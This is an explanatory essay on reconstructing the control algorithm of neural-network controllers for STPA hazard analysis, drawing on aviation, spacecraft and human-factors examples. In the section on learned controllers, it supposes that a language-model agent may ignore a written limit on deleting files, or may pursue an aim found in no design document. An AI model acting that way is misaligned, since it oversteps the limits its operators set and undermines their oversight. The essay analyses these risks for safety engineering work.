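# Reconstructing the control algorithm of a neural-network controller for hazard analysis

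## What STPA needs to know about a controller

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could cause harm. It is based on STAMP, an accident model developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which accidents result from inadequate control. Analysts use older methods, such as fault tree analysis, to find component failures and chains of them. STPA covers these as well as accidents in which every component worked as specified.

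The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander. During the descent, its legs unfolded as planned, and sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and briefly signalled touchdown. The computer then shut off the descent engines, as its software specified. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose *STPA Handbook* is the standard guide to the method, the lander was still 40 metres above the ground.

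An STPA analyst eventually has to explain why a controller, which is anything that issues commands in the system, would issue an unsafe one. Part of the explanation is the control algorithm, the rule by which the controller selects its actions. Engineers write this rule down for conventional software, but a neural network's rule comes from training and isn't documented anywhere. To finish the analysis, the analyst has to get a description of the rule some other way, and how good it must be depends on what it is used for in STPA.

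### The four steps

The analysis begins with losses, which are anything stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission. Analysts then derive hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In Leveson and Thomas's example of an airliner's wheel brakes, one hazard is insufficient deceleration on landing. "Brake failure" would not be a hazard because it is a cause inside one component, and analysts using STPA leave causes until last.

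The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the system as a set of feedback loops. Controllers sit above the things they control, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the brake example, the flight crew is at the top, followed by a computer called the Brake System Control Unit, then the hydraulics and the wheels. The computer's autobrake function applies the brakes automatically when the aircraft lands or when the crew abandons a takeoff. The diagram shows what each controller can command and what it can sense. An arrow from the crew to the computer means only that the crew can send the command, not that the computer will carry it out.

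In the third step the analysts take each command in turn and look for unsafe control actions (UCAs), which are contexts in which giving or withholding the command leads to a hazard. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller omits it when safety requires it;
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

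Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. For the autobrake, one UCA is the absence of a brake command during the landing roll, when the aircraft slows on the runway after touchdown. Another is a brake command during a normal takeoff. The context stated in a UCA has to be the real condition of the aircraft. "The autobrake brakes when it wrongly takes the aircraft to be landing" is a faulty UCA because it includes a cause, and a UCA should describe only behaviour.

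The fourth step identifies causes by building loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could fail to have its intended effect.

### Process model and control algorithm

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely: its hardware may fail, another controller may send it an unsafe command, its process model may be wrong, or its control algorithm may be inadequate. The last two are specific to decision-making and matter most when the controller is a computer or a person.

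The process model is what the controller takes to be true of the thing it controls and of its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas call this the controller's "internal beliefs", for both machines and people. In a brake computer, these beliefs are stored values such as "on the ground" or "skidding". The control algorithm determines the controller's actions based on the process model, earlier inputs and outputs, and other factors. In a pilot, the process model is called a mental model and the control algorithm is called decision-making rules, and analysts approximate both with task analysis.

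A pair of formulas makes the division clear. Let *m* be the process model and *a* the action. Then

*m* = *f*(feedback, previous *m*)

*a* = *g*(*m*, commands received, earlier actions)

where *f* is the way the controller interprets its inputs and *g* is the control algorithm. If *m* does not match the world, the controller can apply a perfectly good *g* and still do something dangerous. If *m* is right and the action is dangerous all the same, the fault lies in *g*.

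The Handbook lists four causes of a flawed process model: the controller receives incorrect feedback, it receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it, the feedback arrives late or never, or the design doesn't include the feedback. It lists three causes of a flawed control algorithm: the specified algorithm is wrong, the programmers implemented a correct specification wrongly, or an algorithm that was once adequate became inadequate as the system or its surroundings changed.

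The line between *f*, *m* and *g* is partly a matter of convention, even for simple machines. A PID controller, the most common kind of industrial regulator, computes its output from three tuning constants. Leveson and Thomas place those constants in the process model because they regard them as beliefs about how the controlled process responds, but another engineer could reasonably call them part of the rule.

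### Why the cause decides the remedy

Suppose the aircraft has touched down with the autobrake armed, but no brake command comes. The Handbook gives two ways a wrong process model could cause this.

In one case, the computer's stored state is that the aircraft has already stopped. When a wheel locks, the anti-skid function releases and reapplies the brakes, and the wheel speed can momentarily read zero while it does so. The reading is correct, but the computer wrongly infers from it that the aircraft has stopped.

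In the other, the aircraft's stored state is still "flying" because no touchdown indication has arrived. That can happen when the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and spin too slowly, when filtering delays the wheel-speed signal, when a crosswind landing produces conflicting air and ground indications, or when a sensor or switch fails.

Leveson and Thomas also describe flaws in the algorithm. The autobrake might not send the command because its logic is written as if an earlier brake command had taken effect. In a related UCA, the command comes too late because of processing delays inside the computer.

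In these examples, the Handbook gives the causes but not the remedies. The remedies are not hard to supply, and they differ by cause.

| Cause | Kind of flaw | A change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed reads zero during anti-skid, so the stored state becomes "stopped" | Process model: correct feedback, wrong interpretation | Require a sustained zero, or a check against inertial data, before accepting "stopped" |
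| No touchdown indication arrives, so the stored state remains "in flight" | Process model: missing or late feedback | Add independent evidence of touchdown; shorten the filtering |
| The logic assumes that an earlier brake command worked | Control algorithm | Add feedback on actual braking and repeat the command if there is none |
| Processing delay holds up the command | Control algorithm | Guarantee a response time for the braking task |

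A better wheel-speed sensor would not fix the first of these cases, because the sensor's reading was correct. The obvious fix for a momentary zero is to wait and see whether it lasts, which is a form of filtering. Applied carelessly to the whole wheel-speed signal, this filtering would lengthen the delay that keeps a landed aircraft classified as "in flight". An analyst who knows only that the brake command was missing cannot choose between these changes, and might pick one that makes the other fault more likely.

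The processing delay also illustrates the split between specification and implementation. The implementation is at fault if the program misses a deadline that the specification set for the brake command, and the specification is at fault if it set no deadline. The aircraft behaves the same way in both cases, so the analyst tells them apart by reading the specification.

### Where knowledge of the algorithm becomes necessary

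To find scenarios using the Handbook's method, the analyst starts with an unsafe action and works backward to its possible causes. Some practitioners found this loose compared with the structured format of the third step. In response, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) set out a more formal procedure. The analyst writes high-level scenarios and looks for solutions to them, then refines the scenarios in more detail and looks for solutions again.

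The high-level scenarios come almost mechanically from the unsafe action. Thomas takes the Mars lander, where the UCA is that the thruster controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air, and generates one scenario for each part of the control loop:

- *Unsafe controller behaviour:* the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, and the controller disables the thrusters anyway.
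- *Unsafe feedback:* the lander is in the air, and the feedback does not show it.
- *Unsafe control execution:* the controller sends no such command, and the lander receives one.
- *Unsafe process behaviour:* no command reaches the thrusters, and they stop regardless.

None of this requires knowing how the controller decides, and neither does identifying the losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions. Even many solutions don't require it. For unsafe behaviour by the thruster controller, Thomas suggests a mechanical interlock, or a requirement that software prevent thruster cutoff without an active landing indication. He notes that the real lander's software lacked that requirement, which contributed to the crash. An analyst can write such a requirement without knowing how the controller works internally. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), which describes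 an earlier version of the procedure, uses refinement only if the analysts have not yet found a solution.

An interlock is often not enough, so the control algorithm still matters. With an autobrake, for example, braking is necessary in the landing roll but dangerous late in a takeoff, so an interlock cannot simply forbid or force the command. It has to determine for itself whether the aircraft has landed, which means it needs its own touchdown evidence and is open to the same errors as the controller it guards.

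During refinement, the analyst examines the inside of the controller. For unsafe controller behaviour, the analyst takes as given that the controller received the correct indication and issued an unsafe command, and has to answer Thomas's question: "Why would <controller> make this decision?" His quick method is to ask the subject-matter experts. In one real project, they produced several causes in under 15 minutes, including a design that made the controller default to a certain action and ignore other inputs. When a project needs more rigour, the analyst goes through a generic model of a controller and looks for causes in its responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal modes, and any other inputs that conflict with the correct one.

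Both methods depend on someone knowing the controller. The experts can answer in a quarter of an hour because they designed it or have read the design. The generic model lists where a cause could be, so the analyst still has to find out what is actually there.

Analysts also need to know the algorithm to trace the effects of wrong feedback. When Thomas refines the unsafe-feedback scenario, he reasons that vibration above a threshold makes the sensor report a touchdown, so vibration in the air will make the controller disable the thrusters. The conclusion about the thrusters holds only because the engineers know that this software cuts the engines on a touchdown signal. Without knowing that rule, an analyst could establish that the signal was wrong but not whether it mattered.

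Thomas lists fourteen applications of the procedure between 2016 and 2024, in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars and software, and reports that every one uncovered critical scenarios that had previously been overlooked. Six of the fourteen are MIT theses. These results are encouraging, but Thomas invented the procedure, and he gives no comparison with a team that spent the same extra effort on the old method. He also concedes that the new method takes longer to teach. Its main value here is that it identifies the step where the analysis lacks the information it needs if nobody can explain the controller.

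### Controllers whose rule nobody wrote

A learned controller chooses its actions using a rule produced by training a neural network. The network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through several layers to produce an output. Engineers choose the layout. The weights typically start out random, and a training program adjusts them in small steps to improve a score, such as how closely the network's actions match a human expert's or how well a simulated vehicle performs under its commands. The resulting mapping from observations to actions is called a policy.

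A small policy might take in eight sensor readings, pass them through two layers of 64 units and output one command. An engineer could inspect all 4,801 of its parameters and still not know what the network will do in a crosswind.

Language-model agents are at the other end of the range. The network in such an agent has billions of weights or more and was trained largely to predict text, then trained further on instructions and tasks. A surrounding program gives the network a written account of its job, the available tools and what has happened so far. The network writes a reply, and the program carries out any command in it, such as running code, sending a message or changing a setting. The program then adds the result to the account and calls the network again. The agent's control algorithm is spread over the weights, the written instructions and the surrounding program, and people wrote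 only the last two.

In STPA terms, the agent's written instructions are closer to a command from a higher controller than to a specification, and the Handbook warns against assuming that a command will be obeyed. How the agent responds to the sentence "do not delete files outside this folder" depends on its weights. In Thomas's account, a controller's responsibilities may be fixed in the design, selected while the system runs, or "developed and changed by the controller as needed". A controller of the last kind can pursue an aim that is not in any of its design documents.

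This makes the Handbook's division of algorithm flaws hard to apply to a trained network. An implementation is flawed if it departs from the specified rule, and a specification is flawed if the rule is unsafe even when the program follows it exactly. Identifying either flaw requires a specified rule. A trained network has a training score and may have a list of safety requirements, but neither defines which action to take in each situation. Many policies can get the same training score yet act differently in situations that training never included.

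One could treat the score as the specification and the network as its implementation. AI alignment researchers make a similar distinction between a badly chosen objective and a network that learned something other than the objective. The distinction is useful, but to apply it the analyst has to know what the network learned, which is the missing information. For the processing delay in the brake computer, she could make the distinction by looking for a deadline in a document.

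Some of the old categories still apply to a neural network. Code that loads the weights wrongly, or that supplies metres where training used feet, is a flawed implementation. Safety requirements also make sense for a network. The third step yields the constraint that the autobrake must brake in the landing roll, however the autobrake is built, and a network can violate that constraint. A rule can also become inadequate over time, when tyres or runways change or when a supplier replaces the model behind an agent. The analyst can often see that something has changed, but to judge whether the change matters, she would have to know what the rule relied on.

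The process model becomes hard to find as well. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) adopts the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's condition that a controller must have or contain a model of the system it controls. If so, a network that controls something well contains such a model in some form, but no stored value is labelled "aircraft stopped". Training produces a single mapping from inputs to actions, and in principle many different pairs of *f* and *g* would compose to give it.

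### What a substitute description has to supply

To be useful in STPA, a description of a learned controller must serve the same purpose as a specification, though it can take a different form. It must meet three requirements in the fourth step.

A reconstructed control algorithm has to predict what the controller will do in contexts that nobody has tested. STPA is a worst-case method, and its scenarios combine conditions, such as a wet runway, a crosswind and a delayed signal, that may never have occurred together in a test or in service, so even an accurate summary of past actions is not enough. An analyst can trace an unfamiliar combination through the logic of written software, and the reconstruction has to support the same kind of reasoning.

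STPA also has to distinguish errors in a controller's model of the situation from errors in its control rules. This distinction is a matter of convention even for a PID controller, so drawing it for a neural network doesn't require a theory of what networks believe. The analyst only needs to know whether the unsafe action would disappear if the controller's model were correct and everything else stayed the same. If it would, the work lies in sensors, signals and their interpretation. If it wouldn't, better information won't remove the hazard.

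Finally, the description has to show what change would remove the unsafe action. Thomas says that, for ordinary controllers, identifying a process model is usually not enough, because the analyst must also find out why it arises to prevent it. In written software the change may be one line. For a learned controller the options are coarser: different training data, a different score, another sensor, new instructions, or a separate mechanism that can overrule the network. Retraining can also alter previously safe behaviour. If engineers fix a missing brake command by making a network more likely to brake, the analyst has to recheck the takeoff roll, where braking is the unsafe action.

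## How software and human controllers are described, and how reliable that is

STPA analysts already accept a specification as the description of a software controller's algorithm, and an account assembled from procedures, interviews and psychology as the description of a person's. A description of a neural network has to compare well with these, though both are less reliable than they first appear.

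### A rule written down in full

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, specifies controllers in SpecTRM-RL, a language that engineers without training in formal logic can read and a computer can execute. A SpecTRM-RL specification is "black box", meaning that it gives the outputs the controller must produce for each set of inputs and leaves out the program's internal data structures. Engineers start with an output and write the conditions that trigger it in an AND/OR table. Each row is a condition, and each column is a combination of conditions. The controller produces the output when the situation matches every entry in at least one column. An asterisk means that the condition doesn't matter in that column.

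Leveson's worked example is an altitude switch, which turns on a device when an aircraft descends through a threshold height. Its rule needs only one column:

| Condition | Required value |
|---|---|
| The switch is in its operational mode | True |
| The switch is inhibited | False |
| The device is already on | False |
| The altitude is below the threshold | True |
| The previous altitude was at or above the threshold | True |

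An analyst can use this table to work out, without a test flight, what the switch will do in a situation that nobody has tried. Suppose the computer restarts when the aircraft is already below the threshold. In SpecTRM-RL, every variable that describes the outside world starts as "unknown". The first reading changes the altitude to "below", but the previous value was "unknown", so the last row fails and the device stays off until the aircraft climbs above the threshold and descends again. Whether this is dangerous depends on the device.

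The language also separates the process model from the control algorithm. Engineers define each inferred state, such as "below the threshold", in its own table, with rules for when an input becomes too old to use. In the example, an altitude reading expires after two seconds. If the switch fails to act, the analyst can check whether the cause was a wrong altitude or a bad rule.

Leveson reports that even this small specification originally contained an error. It merged two sets of operating modes that can apply at the same time, and the error was found only later, using a set of completeness criteria.

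### What the readers of the lander's software missed

The Mars Polar Lander is a more serious case, because experts looked for the fault that probably destroyed it. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the 2000 report of a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, gives premature engine shutdown as the probable cause. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

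NASA had lost the lander's sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. In response, the laboratory assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to draw up a fault tree for the lander's descent. The tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The experts considered the builder's description of how the software was designed and tested, and had no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the lander reached Mars.

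Later accounts of the software appear to conflict. Leveson lists the lander among accidents in which every component "operated as specified", whereas the JPL board found that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". Both can be true if the specification left out part of the intention, as it seems to have done. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying that the software was immune to transient signals, although engineers knew that the sensors produced them. Testing could still have exposed the problem, but Warwick, reporting for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, says that the tests missed the signals because the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, and that engineers did not repeat the tests with the correct wiring.

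A specification therefore reliably describes what a program will do with a touchdown signal. To discover that unfolding legs can produce one, the analyst has to combine the rule with facts about the sensors and the vehicle, which more than 50 capable people with access to the builder did not manage to do. With a neural network, she would face the same difficulty after she had somehow obtained the rule.

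### Task analysis and cognitive work analysis

A procedure manual is the closest thing a human controller has to a specification, but people don't always follow their manuals. Leveson advises starting with the official procedure and confirming that following it would be safe, then asking human-factors experts which departures are likely and what those departures would cause.

Hierarchical task analysis, which the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in the 1960s, is a structured way to describe such a procedure. The analyst states a goal, divides it into subgoals, and writes a "plan" for each level that gives the order and conditions for pursuing them. A pilot's goal of stopping after landing might divide into confirming touchdown, checking that the autobrake is slowing the aircraft, and pressing the brake pedals. The plan would be to do the first two in order and the third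 only if the aircraft isn't slowing. Analysts stop subdividing when the probability of an error at a step, multiplied by the severity of its consequences, is acceptably small.

These plans resemble rows in an AND/OR table and are the part of a task analysis closest to a control algorithm. However, they describe how a competent person does the job when things go roughly as expected. A pilot who has misread the situation, or who faces something the analyst left out, may not follow them.

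Cognitive work analysis was designed for those less predictable situations. It grew out of Jens Rasmussen's research at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, and Kim Vicente's 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis* set it out as a full method. The analyst studies the physical and organisational limits on the work, the decisions it requires, the strategies for making them, the division of labour, and the skills workers need. The result describes the ways someone could do the job, without identifying which one a particular person will use.

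Analysts describe the decisions themselves with Rasmussen's decision ladder. One side goes up from noticing that something needs attention, to observing, to identifying the state of the system. At the top, the person weighs the options against goals. The other side goes down from choosing a task, to choosing a procedure, to carrying it out. Novices may go through every step, but experienced people take shortcuts, such as going straight from a familiar pattern of alarms to a familiar response. In STPA terms, the upward side roughly covers the process model and the downward side the control algorithm. A shortcut skips the top of the ladder, where the two sides meet, so an analyst may have trouble saying what the expert believed about the system before acting.

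Rasmussen also sorted behaviour into three levels, which Harrington (2025) explains with everyday cases in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*. Skill-based behaviour, such as dribbling a football, takes almost no conscious effort. In rule-based behaviour, the person matches the situation to a known response, as a doctor does when diagnosing a common illness. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. The analyst can use the level to decide what sort of mistake to look for. Pilots who move from Boeing to Airbus aircraft learn new routines but retain the old ones, so a pilot acting by rule may apply a Boeing routine in an Airbus. A pilot reasoning from knowledge is more likely to err because of a false assumption about how the aircraft works.

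### The questions STPA analysts ask about people

The *STPA Handbook* gives little guidance on how to use any of this, and several MIT theses have tried to supply it. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued that STPA needed more help with human contributions to accidents in particular. The extension that has become popular is the one by France (2017), in *Engineering for humans*, who wanted a method that engineers could apply without a background in psychology. It consists of three questions, each with a list of prompts:

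- How did the operator choose which action to perform?
- What does the operator know or believe about the system?
- How did the operator come to have that knowledge or those beliefs?

The questions correspond to the control algorithm, the process model and how the controller updates its process model. For the control algorithm, the analyst considers conflicting goals, the available alternatives, time pressure and fatigue, and whether the decision was skill-, rule- or knowledge-based. For the process model, the analyst asks what the operator thought the system was doing and expected it to do next. For the updates, the analyst asks which signals stood out, which ones the operator had stopped monitoring, and how much effort it took to get the others.

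France used the method to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to the pilots' attempts to recover from a stall in the Air France 447 accident. In both cases the aim was to explain why an unsafe action might have seemed appropriate to the person at the time.

Harrington extends the approach from operators to managers and regulators. She replaces the controller's "current state" in Thomas's generic model with its current goal, because people don't have modes like a vending machine's "paid" and "unpaid". She also replaces the machine's interpretation of inputs with human information processing, because a person can't attend to every input. She derives 113 scenario templates from this model and the human-factors literature. Forty-six of them explain how a person could receive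 correct information and still act unsafely.

Her case study is the US system for regulating over-the-counter medical tests. In one unsafe control action, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waits too long to order a manufacturer to correct a faulty test. A template turns this into the prompt that the agency may rarely check a source of reports because the source has seldom contained anything useful. Experts and further research then determine which prompts deserve a full scenario. The templates make the analyst less likely to forget a common human failing, but information about the FDA has to come from someone who knows the agency.

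Harrington justifies using templates by citing earlier research that contradicts a common assumption among engineers, that being human lets them spot human problems unaided.

### An analysis of drivers that did not consult drivers

*Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) is a good example of how analysts fill in human reasoning in practice. At a busy Dutch port, managers use road signs to divert trucks to a holding area when a container terminal closes because of high winds, an IT failure or lack of capacity. Many drivers ignore the signs and go to the closed terminal, where the queue blocks trucks bound for other terminals.

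The analysts identified 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios that could lead to them, then designed a set of 29 measures meant to address every scenario. They worked from port documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of port management, and left interviews with the drivers and other actors for a later stage. To explain the drivers' decisions, they answered France's questions themselves, using what they knew of the system and of a truck driver's situation.

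Phillips and colleagues list 22 scenarios for the single action of driving to a closed terminal. In one, the driver doesn't notice the diversion. In another, he doesn't believe that the holding area is the quickest way in. A more conspicuous sign would help the first driver but not the second, who needs a reason to think that the holding area will get him in sooner. The study doesn't establish which explanation is common, or whether a given one applies to any real driver. The analysts didn't need to know this because they planned for all of them.

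That strategy is sensible when the measures are compatible, but it works less well for cases like the autobrake, where fixing one cause can make another worse.

Phillips and colleagues also doubt that human controllers have an algorithm to find. They argue that a person does not control things as a machine does, "with internal algorithms", and they credit France with noting earlier that no such algorithm can explain human decisions. Fatigue, emotion, awareness of competing goals and ideas about what others intend all affect people's choices. People also proceed by trial and error, changing their strategy as they see its results.

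Fatigue and emotion alone don't establish the point, since a complicated rule could take them as inputs. The argument from trial and error is stronger. If a driver revises his strategy during the afternoon, a description that was right in the morning may be wrong by evening. Phillips and colleagues see a related difficulty with France's method, because an answer to any one of her three questions also partly answers the other two. What a driver believes about the queue affects what he decides to do, and what he wants affects which signs he notices. They therefore merge the three into a single question about what the person is trying to achieve, why and how. If they are right, it is often hard to tell a wrong belief from a bad rule in people as well.

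### Whether two analysts would find the same causes

Two teams that apply STPA to the same system might list different actions and scenarios, even though each numbered list looks systematic. The best-documented evidence comes from a neighbouring field, the evaluation of computer interfaces. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen compared 11 studies in which several evaluators examined the same system with the same method. One of the methods, the cognitive walkthrough, resembles task analysis in that the evaluator goes through a task step by step, asking at each step whether a user would know what to do. Of the problems that at least one of two evaluators found, the average share that both found ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on the study. These figures don't transfer directly to STPA, because usability problems aren't hazards and STPA gives its users more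 structure, but they suggest that analysts using the same method can still get different results.

Harrington's case study allows a rough comparison of two STPA analyses, because she built on an earlier analysis of the same system and marked what she added. Both analyses covered two of the FDA's control actions, approving tests and ordering corrections. Harrington lists 11 unsafe control actions for these, three of them new, including the approval of a test that people cannot use safely. The additions show that analysts can omit items even in STPA's third step, where Leveson and Thomas call the list of *types* of unsafe action provably complete. They don't measure disagreement between independent teams, because Harrington was trying to extend the earlier work.

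The choice of prompts also affects what analysts find. Phillips and colleagues returned to the truck drivers with questions drawn from a different theory of cognition and thought of a motive missing from their first list, although nothing about the port or the drivers had changed. A driver might go to the terminal to see for himself whether it was open.

### Whether people can report their own rules

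The obvious remedy is to ask the drivers. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much that would help.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against such reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

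Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. When asked for a reason, people name a plausible cause, and they are right when that cause is the real one. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson showed that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants.

If this is generally true, Phillips and colleagues lost less than one might expect by answering for the drivers, because the drivers' own explanations would also have been theories. Still, a driver knows things an analyst doesn't, such as what a colleague told him over the phone or whether he saw the sign.

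Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon based their reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), on that difference. They argued that people can accurately report the information they are attending to if they speak while doing the task or immediately afterwards. Thinking aloud may slow people down but generally doesn't change the course of their thinking. Reports become unreliable when a questioner asks people about causes they never attended to, because they then have to infer them. A shopper could not observe the effect of position in her own mind, and even the experimenters saw it only by comparing many people's choices.

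The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, and an analyst can draw fairly definite advice from them. She should ask the driver what he was looking at and what he thought was happening, and treat his answer to "why did you do it?" as a hypothesis. She should expect better reports of knowledge-based decisions, which people work through consciously, than of skilled routines, which leave them little to report. People therefore describe their process models more reliably than their control algorithms.

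A technique called policy capturing puts numbers on the gap between a person's rule and the person's account of it. A judge, for example a doctor or a stockbroker, rates a long series of cases that differ in several cues. The researcher then fits an equation to the ratings:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Here each *x* is a cue, such as a company's earnings or debt, and each *b* is the weight that best reproduces the judge's ratings. The judge separately states how much each cue counted, often by dividing 100 points among the cues. If the judge knows his own policy, the two sets of weights should agree.

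Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that judges consistently overestimated the importance of minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on the major ones. A few cues usually accounted for most of what the equation could predict, but judges spread their points more evenly, so someone who believes he weighs eight factors may be using about three.

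Later work suggests that judges understand their own policies somewhat better than this. In experiments published in 1989 and 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed students several sets of fitted weights and asked which was theirs. Many picked out their own, so they evidently knew more about their policies than they could express as points. The fitted weights are also an imperfect standard. When two cues rise and fall together across the cases, the equation can't be used to determine which one the judge relied on, so part of the judges' apparent error may come from the statistics. Researchers have since run the same comparison on language models.

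An equation can also predict a judge's ratings well without resembling the way the judge thinks. Paul Hoffman, who introduced this use of regression in 1960, called such a model "paramorphic" for that reason. The fit holds for the kinds of cases the judge rated, but an unusual case may involve a consideration that never varied in the study.

### The standard that descriptions of people meet

Descriptions of people fall well short of the three requirements for a substitute control algorithm. A captured policy can predict a person's decisions, but only in cases similar to those the person has already judged. Task analysis and cognitive work analysis cover more cases, but they describe what a competent person should do or what someone could do. None of these methods lets an analyst trace an untested combination of events to a definite action, as she can with Leveson's altitude switch.

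The distinction between wrong beliefs and bad rules is still useful, mainly for organising questions. It helps analysts consider both kinds of cause, and a well-timed interview may reveal what a particular person believed. But in the port study, the analysts assigned beliefs and motives to drivers without evidence from the drivers themselves.

Descriptions of human controllers are more useful for choosing a remedy. Designers can make a sign more visible or a shortcut less attractive without knowing which driver has which motive. Leveson adds training, and audits that detect when people have begun to depart from the procedure, which can also work without much knowledge of the individual.

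For human controllers, analysts accept a broad list of plausible reasons why a person might go wrong, reviewed by someone who knows the work, with a defence against each. An equally good list for a neural network would match current practice for human controllers but fall short of the practice for software. It would also be harder to write, because the lists for people draw on decades of research into attention, memory and habit, and an analyst cannot assume that a network goes wrong in the same ways.

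## What published hazard analyses do when the controller is a neural network

Several teams have published STPA analyses of systems that contain a neural network. At the point in the fourth step where an analyst would normally examine the control algorithm, some teams instead describe the network's training, some describe the beliefs of the person supervising it, and others rely on a separate mechanism that limits what the network can do.

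### A network that flies in formation

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. Engineers would train the network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and earns a score for each result. A safety pilot aboard the wingman would be ready to take over.

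In the control structure, the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to a run-time assurance module, a separate program that corrects any command that would bring the aircraft too close to the lead aircraft or take it out of the permitted airspace. The module passes the result to a selector, which also receives the safety pilot's commands. An envelope protection monitor switches the selector to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as airspeed, or if the pilot asks for control.

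The analysts looked for unsafe control actions on each of these connections. For the one leaving the network, they found four:

| What the network does | Cause given | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a command that would endanger the aircraft or end the test early | Training did not consider safety constraints | Penalise violations in training, or use the run-time assurance module during training |
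| Sends no command | A fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| Sends a command too early or too late | The network is out of step with the other components | Synchronise them, for example with one clock |
| Sends no data to the recorder | A design flaw or lack of time | Check the data and the timing, and alert the crew if recording fails |

Only the first row is about what the network decides, and the cause listed there is a shortcoming of the training, which would apply equally to any network trained for this job. The row doesn't identify a situation in which the network would send the dangerous command. If engineers had written the controller, the listed cause might be that its logic assumes the lead aircraft will hold its speed, and an analyst could then ask what happens when the lead slows down.

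That is reasonable, since the purpose was to find requirements before development, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress. But once the network exists, an analyst needs something more specific, and it isn't clear where she would get it. The control structure includes a channel through which the network would give the crew its status and an "explanation of plan", but the table's requirement for this channel covers only the reporting of faults.

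### Looking for the cause in training

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue that analysts should examine the training. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components, most often self-driving vehicles. In 29 of the 31, the analysts modelled only the system in operation, and in all of them the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component. Qi and colleagues consider both practices inadequate for neural networks, because the cause of a failure may lie in the data, the training or the network's internal structure, and analysts who study only the system in operation may never find it.

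DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, adds control loops for the stages of development. In these loops, the developers are controllers, and their training decisions are control actions that can be unsafe. DeepSTPA also divides the network into layers and treats each one as a component with its own function.

Qi and colleagues apply hazard analysis to automatic emergency braking that uses a neural network called a deep Q-network. The network estimates the total future reward for each action available to the car, and the system usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The unsafe control actions include a developer's "incomplete reward function design", such as leaving out a secondary goal, and a wrong hyperparameter, a setting engineers choose before training. Inside the network, an early layer may scan the input too coarsely and lose information, or the estimated reward may differ from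 the true one. Causes of a wrong estimate include poor generalisation to new situations and rewards that come too rarely during training. Remedies include more varied training data and extra rewards for intermediate progress.

An analyst can learn useful information by reading the reward function and interviewing the developer who wrote it. If a car's reward function penalises collisions but not needless braking, the analyst can predict that the car may brake for no reason, and the developer can add a penalty. The analyst can predict only a tendency, though, because the reward function doesn't determine a single policy.

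The division into layers helps less. Engineers fix the layers before training, so a diagram of them looks the same whether the weights are trained or random, and it can't show the learned rule. The faults Qi and colleagues list are known weaknesses of deep Q-networks in general. Any such network will misjudge the reward in some situations, and the analyst needs to know which ones. By the *STPA Handbook*'s standard, a wrong estimate is also a cause, so it belongs in a loss scenario.

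Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of emergency braking. They rate DeepSTPA more comprehensive at finding hazards and causes, but also more costly and difficult. These are their own ratings, based on the larger number of control actions in the model. They don't report whether the longer list would help an engineer explain a particular failure to brake. *RL-STPA* (2026), a later adaptation, also starts from the view that STPA's steps need to be reinterpreted for trained policies.

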